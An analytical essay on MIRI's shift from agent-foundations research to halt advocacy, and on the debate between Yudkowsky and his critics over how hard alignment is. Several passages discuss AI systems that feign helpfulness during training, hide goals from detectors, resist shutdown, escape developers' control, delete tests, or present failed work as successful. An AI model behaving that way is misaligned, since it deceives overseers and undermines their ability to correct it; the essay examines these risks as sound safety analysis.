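The agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team but had since turned to other priorities. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time.

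MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, funded by donations made specifically for it. They decided that parting ways made the most sense, citing a lack of time, but did not say what was wrong with the alternatives. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and reported no scientific failure.

In a comment on the MIRI (2024) newsletter, one reader argued that the benefit of a pause is that people can use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host research that it thinks somebody has to do eventually. The reader added that even if the plan is to leave alignment to more intelligent people, those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

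This is a good objection. If MIRI expects no halt, the theory will probably come too late, but if it is working for a halt that lasts decades, slow theoretical research is one of the things the halt is for. MIRI could answer that a small organisation has to focus on getting the halt first. That explains why the team was no longer central, but the umbrella arrangement would have taken much less attention than running the team. MIRI did not end all its technical work in 2024, and according to *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser*, it was still supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research in December 2025.

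### From theorems to treaties

MIRI's main research team now works on governance. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) announced a technical governance team of Thiergart and Peter Barnett that planned to grow to five to eight people by the end of the year. The team studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that developers use for the most advanced AI, and how a chip could provide tamper-proof evidence of what it is being used for. A halt to advanced AI development depends on the answers, because few governments would stop if they couldn't check that their rivals had stopped too.

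The team also commented on American draft standards and took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In 2025 it compared four futures. In one, governments regulate AI as lightly as they do now, and in another, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The team concluded that only a future with an off switch and a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It then drafted an international agreement to show what a halt might involve. The ranking depends on the team's estimate of the danger, and someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rank the futures differently.

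MIRI had little to show for the first year of its new strategy. A reader of its late 2024 update complained that the post contained hardly any details of what MIRI had done, and asked why anyone should fund MIRI over other groups. A member of MIRI's communications team conceded that the post gave few details. The employee said that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing long projects, and that donors could reasonably wait until it made a proper appeal.

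### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The largest of those projects was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They also write that the situation "is not hopeless", because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and people can still prevent it. In 2022 Yudkowsky had considered survival unattainable. He was no more hopeful about solving alignment in 2025, but he and Soares now saw a way to survive without solving it first.

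In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander described the book as MIRI's bet that the public was tired of carefully tested, evasive messages and might turn against AI if somebody made the case plainly. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Albergotti (2025) in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. He admitted that some people might be put off, but said somebody had to tell the public what was happening and "see how the world responds".

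The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its endorsers included Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it essential and others dismissed it. The earlier post was still being discussed in 2025, when *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and policy site Lawfare, began with "Death With Dignity".

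Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares received millions of views, but MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book earned. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, though this may have been politeness. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact and didn't know how much of the response would lead to action.

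### Who pays for it

In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had about $10 million in reserve and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, so it asked for $6 million, enough to bring its reserves to two years of spending. It didn't know whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund advocacy.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money. The total of $3.4 million was a little over half the target, but it was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. The 155 donors who had given before provided 62% of the individual donations, a sign that many earlier supporters accepted the new strategy.

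Two gifts in early 2026 mattered much more. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. As in 2020, most of MIRI's new money came from very few people, but this time the donors could see what it was doing.

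MIRI's median plan for 2026 was to spend $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research, most of it on governance. At the end of 2025 about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked full time on communications. In 2018 MIRI had been recruiting Haskell programmers. The two recruits that Stewart (2025) announced in *MIRI Newsletter 124* were a data scientist and a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council.

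### MIRI in 2026

MIRI now publishes daily news through AI StopWatch, a news and commentary service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), it covers the other subjects because readers who come for them may then listen to MIRI's views on the long-term risk. In the same update, MIRI reported an article in The Hill calling on the US government to lead a global halt, six new papers by its governance team, and translations of the book into seven languages.

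MIRI was also trying to organise a march on Washington. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 443* advertised the plan, in which people promise to come only if 100,000 sign up. This spares them the risk of joining a tiny march, but they have no obligation to come if the total falls short.

Politicians were paying some attention. Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, September 2026). In April Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the threat, but said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. This is some way short of the halt MIRI wants, but MIRI quickly asked its supporters to use the statement when writing to their representatives.

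In the autumn, MIRI published "Meeting the moment", a post responding to researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a series of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI also published a memo arguing that AI agents may soon be able to keep themselves running without people, so nobody should count on being able to shut them down.

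In November it began a public advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong user rcc (2026) welcomed the effort but doubted that the video would persuade anyone new to the subject, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would kill people, and most viewers already agree that extinction is bad. Another user replied that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes before the arguments.

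## Does MIRI's failure show that alignment is nearly impossible?

MIRI would have much less reason to campaign for a halt if researchers could align superintelligence in time. Yudkowsky is almost certain that they can't. His reasons include technical arguments about how people build AI, whose strength doesn't depend on MIRI's record, and MIRI's experience of working on alignment for nearly twenty years without solving it.

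*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 points, gives the technical arguments. Yudkowsky posted it in June 2022, two months after "Death With Dignity", and called it a poorly organised set of rants. He did not think alignment was impossible in principle. He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

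Yudkowsky expected the textbook to contain simple ideas that are hard to find. For decades, most neural networks passed their signals through a fairly complicated function called a sigmoid, which made networks with many layers difficult to train. Researchers eventually found that max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, works much better. Yudkowsky thought alignment would have such answers too, but that people would build the first dangerous AI before finding them.

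His standard for success was low. He would accept an AI that carried out some enormous, useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so critics can't answer him by saying that he wants a mathematical proof of safety. He thinks alignment is nearly impossible for people using present methods in the time they have. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) had already objected to a similar confusion, in which some readers took "very dire" to mean "hopeless".

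### The arguments in "AGI Ruin"

Engineers usually learn to solve difficult problems through failed attempts. Yudkowsky argued that they can't do this with an AI capable of killing everyone, because if it is misaligned, nobody will be left to fix it. Researchers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but the first system with that capability has to be aligned.

They also have a deadline, because Yudkowsky still expected other developers to catch up with the leader within about two years. The leader can't solve this by building something weak and safe. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that the leader would have to use its AI to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else, and that any AI capable of that would be dangerous if misaligned.

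The next arguments are about training. If people reward a system for answers they approve of, a system whose goal is to help them will score well, but so will one that has a different goal and has worked out that it should look helpful for now. Training responds to the scores, so it can't directly favor the helpful system when both score the same. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew a general way to put a particular goal into a system or to check that it was there.

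The people who score answers also make systematic errors, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A system that learns to predict their ratings will therefore score higher in training than one that learns to be useful, and the difference will come entirely from the cases where the raters are wrong.

Yudkowsky thought that ability was easier to instil than good goals. False beliefs on any subject lead a system to make wrong predictions, which training corrects. But training won't correct a goal that produces good behaviour in every training situation and terrible behaviour elsewhere. He therefore expected a system's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour, as had happened when humans, whom evolution had selected for reproducing, invented contraception. In a post for MIRI, Soares called the point where this happens the "sharp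 left turn" and expected many of a system's existing alignment properties to break there.

Some safety methods might also work on weak systems and fail on strong ones. A system can't try to deceive its operators until it understands that it has operators and what they are looking for. Yudkowsky asked readers to guess that deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem. About half of the other problems would then first appear in systems that can already hide them. Researchers might build a detector for dangerous thoughts and train the system until the detector stops finding any, but this would partly remove the dangerous thoughts and partly teach the system to have ones the detector misses.

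These arguments explain how training could go wrong, but not how often it would. Two systems with the same scores may have very different goals, and ordinary training might produce the helpful one nine times out of ten or one time in a million. Yudkowsky's main evidence on this was human evolution, which he considered the only known case of an outside process producing a general intelligence.

### What Christiano accepted and rejected

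Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) gave the most detailed answer later that month. Christiano began with 19 points of agreement. He thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. He expected that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure wouldn't force them to solve it. He also agreed that no existing plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of revision.

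He then listed 27 disagreements. He accepted that people would have to get the first critical system right, but he thought Yudkowsky often wrongly concluded from this that they could learn nothing useful from experiments beforehand. Researchers can deliberately create small examples of deception, for instance, and try to cure them. If they fail, other problems hardly matter, and if they succeed, they can study those problems next. Yudkowsky had allowed for experiments like this in his own list, but he doubted that people would foresee every problem they needed to reproduce, or that cures found in a laboratory would still work on a much more capable system.

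Christiano also saw no reason for a single large leap from safe systems to dangerous ones. Developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable, so each set of corrections only has to hold until the next. This is probably their most important technical disagreement. Gradual growth in capability gives people many chances to notice that a method has stopped working, while a sudden jump may make several methods fail together before anybody has time to respond.

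He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because people can choose what to train for. He suggested that if careful, friendly people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, those humans might stay friendly until they were far beyond present human abilities. Vanessa Kosoy, the infra-Bayesianism researcher who had challenged Yudkowsky in April, objected in a later review of the dispute that friendly humans already exist, so breeders would have something to select, but nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from.

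In the comments on Christiano's reply, one researcher argued against Yudkowsky that children come to care about dogs and people, not just the sensations they cause, so at least one learning process reliably produces goals about the outside world. Another commenter answered that nobody chose those goals in advance. If evolution counts as the designer, it selected for having offspring but produced people who love dogs. The example is good evidence that a mind can learn to care about real things, but developers also need to decide which things an AI will care about.

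### The shutdown formula

Only one of the 43 points in *AGI Ruin*, the one on corrigibility, uses a failure of MIRI's own research as evidence. A corrigible AI accepts correction, which includes letting people change its goals or shut it down. Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula describing an agent that accepts being switched off but doesn't try to get itself switched off.

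An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee illustrates the difficulty. It can't fetch coffee if it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing its off switch. Its designers could give it points for being switched off. If it gets fewer points for this than it expects from the coffee, it will still stop people from pressing the switch, and if it gets more, it will press the switch itself. The designers could try to make the two exactly equal, but then the AI would be indifferent to the switch and have no reason to repair it if it breaks or to build the same switch into a successor.

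Christiano thought MIRI's failure to find a formula was weak evidence that corrigibility was unworkable. In his view, Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment was so difficult came largely from his own experience working on it. But Christiano argued that society had put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields solve routinely. He concluded that people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was. He added that it might be very hard, and that humanity might fail even if it was easy.

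Yudkowsky had another argument about corrigibility that doesn't depend on MIRI. He compared training an AI to accept shutdown with teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer 555 to 222 + 222. You might train it to give this answer in familiar exercises, but everything else it knows about addition leads to 444, so the exception will probably fail in unfamiliar problems. Kosoy was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about alignment generally, but shared his pessimism about finding a formula for corrigibility. MIRI's failure therefore matters as evidence mainly to readers who don't find the arithmetic comparison convincing.

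### How much can one failure prove?

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this. The numbers below are invented, and their only purpose is to show which of them matter. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that alignment is equally likely to be near-impossible or tractable, and that MIRI would fail 99% of the time if it were near-impossible. After MIRI fails, the probability that it is near-impossible becomes

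P(near-impossible | failure) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × f)

where f is the chance that MIRI would have failed even on a tractable problem. If f is 90%, the answer is 52%. If f is 50%, it is 66%.

People can agree on everything else here and still disagree about f. Christiano in effect thought it was high. MIRI's failure provides about 0.14 bits of evidence that alignment is nearly impossible if f is 90%, and almost one bit if f is 50%. For this evidence alone to raise the probability that alignment is nearly impossible from 50% to 99%, f would have to be 1%, meaning that MIRI was almost certain to solve alignment if anybody could.

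That is very hard to believe about an organisation as small as MIRI, which did much of its work without outside review. Bad execution and a flawed theory, two of the causes Soares considered for the 2017 project's failure, could also have ruined work on a tractable problem. Kosoy blamed MIRI's choice of tools, because she thought much of its research wrongly treated reasoning in general as formal proof. If she is right, f should be higher still.

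However, MIRI had tried to make its problems easier, by assuming unlimited computing power or by asking only for an agent that could be switched off safely. Capable people failing at the easy version seems more worrying than their failing at the whole problem. MIRI also solved one of its hard problems, with logical induction, so its researchers weren't simply incapable of this sort of work. These are decent reasons to put f below 90%. But a version that is easier in one respect may be harder in another. A company doesn't need an exact formula for corrigibility if it can train a system to accept correction reliably enough.

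"Tractable" is also too vague, because it covers both a problem that five good mathematicians could solve in a few years and one that would take 10,000 researchers half a century. MIRI's failure is strong evidence against alignment being the first kind of problem, but almost no evidence against it being the second. In the following example, which also uses invented numbers, three levels of difficulty start out equally likely.

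| Difficulty of alignment | Probability before | Chance that MIRI fails | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small team could solve it in a few years | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| A large field could solve it in decades | 33% | 98% | 45% |
| Near-impossible | 33% | 99% | 46% |

The probability that alignment is near-impossible rises from 33% to 46%, but nearly all of the increase comes from ruling out that a small team could have solved it. The two remaining possibilities are still about equally likely. The difference between a near-impossible problem and one that takes decades may not matter much to somebody who thinks AGI is only a few years away, because neither would be solved in time. Yudkowsky's claim was about the time available, so the failure supports him better if AGI is near. But if time is the obstacle, delay is more useful, because a large field with decades to work might succeed.

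Other groups' failures are also evidence. If ten separate groups had each failed, and each would have failed 90% of the time on a tractable problem, the probability that alignment is nearly impossible would rise from 50% to about 72%. If each would have failed only 50% of the time, it would rise to 99.9%. But this calculation assumes that the groups failed independently. The few people who had tried original approaches shared many assumptions, and if all ten groups made the same mistake, their failures would provide little more evidence than a single failure.

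Christiano thought Yudkowsky made a related mistake about other people's research. Yudkowsky would find a flaw in one way of implementing an idea, such as using a detector of bad thoughts during training, and become pessimistic about the whole idea. But future researchers can implement it differently, and they will know more than anyone does now. A critic has to show that the flaw would survive those researchers' best attempts to remove it. Yudkowsky had specific objections to many proposals, so he wasn't just generalising from MIRI. But an objection to the present version of a proposal is weaker evidence than he took it to be.

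Few researchers seem to have drawn Yudkowsky's conclusion. One wrote that only Yudkowsky and some core MIRI people thought prosaic alignment was impossible, though it might be very hard. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, was among those who thought it possible. Their disagreement with Yudkowsky isn't independent evidence that they are right, because people who think a problem is impossible tend not to work on it.

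### Do unknowns help or hurt?

If MIRI's failure can't tell us how hard alignment is, perhaps we should be very uncertain, but Kosoy argued that this uncertainty is itself a reason to worry. In her 2023 review of the dispute, she largely accepted Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky was overconfident. But she thought Christiano had not answered Yudkowsky's point that an overlooked problem in a rocket is far more likely to make it explode than to save fuel. A future in which people flourish is a narrow target, and things you don't know about usually make you miss a narrow target.

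She argued that such surprises should be expected because nobody has a good theory of when a neural network that does well in training will also do well elsewhere. A method that looks safe on paper may therefore fail in practice for reasons nobody has thought of. She compared the situation to a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the blast away from Earth, using a technique it doesn't understand. Few people would be reassured to hear that nobody had proved the technique would fail.

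Kosoy concluded that people should stop advancing AI and think for a long time. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't support near-certainty of doom. She was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because she expected AGI to take longer and partly because she thought her own research might solve problems that MIRI had failed to solve.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had started from the opposite assumption earlier that year. He argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even with very little of what Yudkowsky called dignity. He imagined a future in which the alignment field barely grew, had no surprising insights, and left many sensible precautions untried. Karnofsky thought a takeover was a fairly specific event, so he put most of the burden of proof on people who were certain it would happen.

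He described how luck might be enough. In his scenario, a company trains an AI of roughly human ability, mostly by having it predict human writing, so it learns ordinary human concepts, such as doing what somebody hopes you will do. A little more training might then make it act on that concept. Deceiving its supervisors would also earn rewards, but an AI at this level might find it too difficult to deceive them consistently if they made even basic checks. The company could add simple precautions, such as training other AIs to look for signs of danger and rewarding them for warnings that turn out to be right.

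If this worked, aligned AIs might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They could do alignment research, find security holes before hostile systems did, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments acted. Karnofsky expected all of it to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, as he thought most successful human projects do. Even a badly flawed effort might still prevent a catastrophe.

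He named three main objections. AI might become much more capable than its supervisors too quickly for the human-level stage to help. Even human-level AI might have ambitious goals of its own. A few misaligned systems might do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent. He thought each objection was less than 50% likely to be right. But if any one of them would ruin the plan, and they are independent with probabilities just below 50%, the chance that all three are wrong is only a little over 12.5%. So his modest estimate of success is consistent with taking the objections very seriously. It is still far higher than Yudkowsky's, which was below 0.1%.

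Kosoy and Karnofsky were both reasoning from ignorance, and they reached different conclusions because she called survival the narrow target and he called takeover the specific event. Neither description can settle the question, because the answer depends on what ordinary training tends to produce. Disaster requires several things to go wrong if training tends to produce systems that do roughly what people mean, but survival requires several things to go right if it tends to produce systems with goals of their own that happen to score well. Christiano noted that there are many possible ways for alignment to succeed, which makes the target wider than any single proposal suggests. But some unknown problem with neural networks could make several of them fail at once.

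Karnofsky's case also depended partly on how models were trained. In 2023, when he was writing, training consisted mostly of predicting text, with only small amounts of reward for results. He considered this favourable, because a system has less to gain from deceiving its supervisors if they rarely reward it for the outcome of long tasks, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. By 2026 companies were spending billions of dollars on environments in which models practise tasks for reward, which weakens this part of his case.

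### The evidence by 2026

In April 2026 a LessWrong user compared Yudkowsky's list, point by point, with four years of progress. The user still agreed with most of it but concluded that Christiano had predicted the future better. Christiano had written that developers would train AI on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects that at first involved many people. This was a good description of how companies were building coding agents by 2026. He had also expected AI to help noticeably with research before it could double the pace of research.

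The user complained that Yudkowsky's arguments relied mostly on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", which let him dismiss any example of a well-behaved model by saying it wasn't powerful enough yet. A commenter thought the comparison was too kind to Christiano, who had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano had also become less confident of a gradual transition, and by then gave only a 40% chance that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

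The user observed that AI agents accepted an enormous variety of tasks, did not resist changes to their instructions, and followed the new ones. This is roughly the behaviour, called corrigibility, for which MIRI could not find a formula. Companies had trained systems to behave this way without one, so MIRI's failure was a poor guide to what people could achieve in practice, at least with systems of that ability.

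But Yudkowsky had written that people might manage to train this behaviour in familiar situations. He expected it to break in unfamiliar ones, and thought that many of the reasons for resisting correction might occur only to a highly intelligent system. One critic of the reassessment similarly argued that current agents don't pursue goals consistently enough for us to learn much from their obedience. The reassessment also came before the incidents later in 2026 in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. Those incidents make it harder to say that current systems accept human control in general, even if most of them follow new instructions most of the time.

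Earlier coding models sometimes deleted the tests their programs were supposed to pass. A participant in the discussion reported that newer models did this less often, so developers can evidently reduce such behavior once they notice it. But others said that leading models still presented unsuccessful work as successful, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had documented and many users had seen. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that training rewards whatever looks good to the people scoring it. Such misrepresentation matters more for superhuman systems than deleted tests do, because a missing test is easy to spot, while a subtly exaggerated research result may take an expert weeks to check.

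The evidence most relevant to superhuman systems concerns the tests for alignment. Another critic said that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and its most recent report on alignment risk gave less and less justified assurance that its models were aligned. Anthropic's methods for detecting a model with consistently bad goals relied partly on the model being unable to hide them, and newer models were getting closer to being able to do so. This matches Yudkowsky's prediction that some methods would stop working as models became more capable. The evidence shows that people had less reliable ways to check the newer models' goals, not that those goals were worse.

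Christiano and Karnofsky both hoped that AI would help to solve alignment before it became too dangerous. In the reassessment, the LessWrong user claimed that one of Yudkowsky's points about this had failed. Yudkowsky had said that you can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, meaning that an AI good enough at useful work will also be good at dangerous work. The user answered that training on one kind of task improves a model at that task much faster than at others, so companies could train models specifically to review transcripts for bad behaviour or to detect cheating.

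A critic replied that the largest improvements between generations of models still improve all abilities at once, so models trained as software engineers become better lawyers too. Worse, the critic argued, companies find it easiest to train models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, which include much of the work of building more capable AI. Alignment research often depends on judging whether a concept makes sense, which is harder to reward. Another commenter disagreed and cited published work in which AI systems discovered better ways to attack language models' defences and studied how weaker supervisors can train stronger systems. The commenter considered these results stronger than anything comparable on automating the development of more capable AI. The critic did not think they were central examples of the work needed to align superintelligence. The comparison may also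 be misleading, because companies have commercial reasons not to publish their best methods for making AI more capable.

How much anyone should learn from years of mostly manageable failures depends on how danger grows with ability. One commenter suggested that it might follow the same shape as the max(x, 0) function in neural networks. If c is a system's capability and T is the level at which it could escape control, the danger would be something like

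D(c) = max(0, c − T)

Capability could then rise by the same amount every month while the danger stayed at zero, until one ordinary-looking improvement took a system past T. Researchers could infer from each earlier safe model only that T was higher than that model's capability. They couldn't tell how much higher, or whether the methods that kept the model under control would still work above T.

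Real systems probably don't have such a sharp threshold, since deception and cheating have already appeared in milder forms that people can study. If there were one, good behaviour below it would not be evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view, and he would still need some other reason to be nearly certain about what happens above it.

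## Does MIRI's record count against theory-first research?

If MIRI failed because it put theory before experiments, other groups should stop working that way, even though the failure can't settle how hard alignment is. But there are at least five explanations of MIRI's record, and only one of them counts against theory in general.

| Explanation of MIRI's record | What it predicts for other theory groups |
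|---|---|
| Theory is the wrong method | They fail too, whatever mathematics they use |
| MIRI chose the wrong formal tools | Groups that use statistics or learning theory get further than groups that use logic |
| MIRI was too small, and its researchers thought too much alike | Larger groups, or a wider variety of small ones, do better |
| Secrecy cut off correction | Groups that publish find their mistakes sooner |
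| Time ran short | They make real progress, but too slowly to influence how people build AGI |

More than one of these explanations may be true. MIRI's own programmes partly test the secrecy explanation, because MIRI hid nearly all of the 2017 research directions but kept publishing work from agent foundations. In 2022 Rob Bensinger explained that Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer putting their own effort into any of MIRI's research projects. They thought the work had produced some results, but too slowly to matter before AGI arrived. MIRI parted with its theorists two years later for the same reason. Secrecy may well have hurt the hidden projects, but it doesn't explain why the published theory was also too slow.

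### Dewey's doubts

In 2017, a year after Open Philanthropy's review, Daniel Dewey made the most careful case against agent foundations. He was then leading the foundation's work on technical AI safety. He had trouble getting a crisp statement of MIRI's reasons, so he settled on a simple version. In that version, people won't be able to intervene once an advanced AI is powerful enough. If they lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Somebody should therefore do the basic science first. Dewey took this argument seriously because basic science had often proved useful in ways nobody could have predicted, as Turing's had.

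Dewey also agreed that the existing theories were unsatisfying. One was AIXI, the formal version of the brute-force recipe that Soares had discussed in 2015. But Dewey couldn't find any case where someone had used such a complete description of reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, which he considered a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

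He saw two ways a good theory might never reach practice. An ideal reasoner usually needs far too much computing power, so engineers would have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Or the theory might use the wrong concepts for the system. For example, you can perhaps describe a neural network as a rough version of ideal induction, but that doesn't do much to explain why it misclassified a bus as an ostrich.

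Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature theory of agent foundations would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming researchers did relatively little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% once he took the other work into account.

He preferred instead to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on Paul Christiano's argument that such a system doesn't have to copy human judgement perfectly. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they don't want to be killed. A system with a roughly correct idea of what people want will ask them questions and avoid manipulating them, which gives them a chance to correct its remaining mistakes. Christiano compared the range of behaviour that is good enough to a huge crater with the ideal at the bottom, so developers only have to land somewhere inside it.

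Dewey expected that if a lack of theory caused trouble, some of it would probably appear early, in systems too weak to do great harm, and that researchers would then notice that they needed the theory. Soares replied that it would be particularly hard to work out late in development how to point a system's thinking at the right problems. He compared this to the decision by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. The decision looked small, but it is still a major source of security holes.

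Soares also corrected the idea that he expected every flaw to be fatal. He thought an AGI design with a serious flaw would most likely not work. He also thought it likely that the system would be obviously misaligned, and that its developers would know better than to use it but wouldn't be able to fix it in a reasonable time.

Dewey was right about what kind of system was coming. Companies built today's AI by training it on human writing and human approval, and agent foundations played no visible part. But his 10% was an estimate of how useful the theory would be once it was mature. MIRI's theory never matured, so MIRI's record doesn't test his doubt that a successful theory would help.

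He also saw the lack of support from AI researchers as evidence against agent foundations. The outside reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately and praised one of them, so he didn't think bad communication was enough to explain the researchers' lack of interest. But MIRI's decision theory pointed the other way. He was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because the few philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously thought so, yet it had won over hardly any others in the profession.

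Despite all this, Dewey thought MIRI's theory group was about the right size and should carry on. He thought that few others would do the work, and that a 10% chance of something very helpful was worth having.

### The critics after 2020

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who was finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside wrote that the older, mathematical approaches to AI safety had not made much progress. They thought deep learning was hard to describe in the exact, universal terms that researchers using these approaches wanted. They cited computer vision as a precedent. Researchers treated it as applied mathematics in the 1980s and had largely worked out the geometry by the 1990s, but neural networks trained on enormous numbers of pictures later became the dominant method.

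Hendrycks and Woodside mainly criticized the habit of assuming a superintelligence and asking how to prove it completely safe. Nobody knows what such a system will be like, so researchers who start there get almost no feedback on whether they are making progress. Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that proof of complete safety was the wrong standard. Nobody has proved that RSA, an encryption method that much of the internet relies on, is unbreakable. Security engineers try to make attacks harder, and raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% is a big improvement because it prevents nine out of ten failures.

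This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants a proof of safety, but Soares had told Dewey that he didn't expect AGI code to be "literally proven-safe", and Yudkowsky's standard was lower still. Soares and Yudkowsky disagree with Hendrycks and Woodside about whether a very capable system would find any remaining failure. Hendrycks and Woodside answered that if you imagine an AI attacker with unlimited ability, you should also imagine equally able AI systems defending against it, though they admitted that the defenders might collude with the attacker.

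Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that much experimental work simply makes AI more capable. They plotted how well image-recognition systems detected unfamiliar inputs against how accurately they recognised ordinary ones, and the two improved together. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better classifier. They wanted researchers to measure both, and to count only improvements in detection beyond that trend as safety progress.

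Scott Aaronson, who had praised logical induction in 2016, took a year's leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Reform AI Alignment*, he used the branches of Judaism to describe the field. He wrote that the "Orthodox" branch, which included Yudkowsky and MIRI, had little interest in safety research on existing systems. His own "Reform" branch saw such research as one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas were promising. Daniel Kokotajlo, who agreed more with the Orthodox, replied in the comments that half of Aaronson's eight contrasts between the two misrepresented the Orthodox. He said they knew very well that feedback from reality was valuable, and were pessimistic because they thought it was so hard to get. He asked how anyone would learn to handle a deceptive AGI by studying an image generator.

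In a talk that same month, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson explained why he had avoided the subject for so many years. He believes a science needs either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, because otherwise researchers can't tell when they have gone wrong. Alignment seemed to have neither, and he thought people in that situation risk working on whatever their leaders say is important.

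Aaronson was more direct about MIRI on Daniel Filan's podcast (2023). Its work had looked to him like "almost a form of theology". He didn't mean this as an insult, since people have always used that word for reasoning about beings far cleverer than themselves. As an outsider, he would have felt bad saying that he saw no clear progress, but he pointed out that many of the field's leaders now said the same. He said that quantum computing had advanced for decades with hardly any experiments because it had a precise theory, and deep learning had advanced with hardly any theory because it had so much data. String theorists were short of both, but had made some progress by isolating small pieces that they could study exactly.

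Logical induction seems to be such a piece. If the proof had been wrong, any competent mathematician could have found the mistake. Nobody could check whether logical induction would help make an AI safe, but Aaronson had a similar difficulty with his own work. When Filan asked how stopping students from cheating with GPT would help with the larger danger, Aaronson compared that work to research on P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Researchers there have solved many problems that seem to lie on any path to the answer, though they have no idea how long the path is.

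MIRI could defend logical induction in the same way, and Soares more or less did when he told Dewey that any system reasoning realistically about the world will have to deal with mathematical claims it can't check. But researchers can easily be wrong about which problems every approach has to solve. Language models now make useful guesses about mathematical claims they can't check, and their builders didn't need logical induction.

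One LessWrong commenter thought Aaronson's own rule was an argument for theory, because if nobody can experiment more than once on an AI capable of killing everyone, rigorous mathematics is the only option left. Aaronson expected to have something to experiment on, because he thought AI would learn to deceive people gradually. He said that when somebody asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it wrote a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. He thought this was about as good as a preschooler's attempt at deception. He agreed with Yudkowsky that if skilled deception arrived all at once, humanity would probably be doomed.

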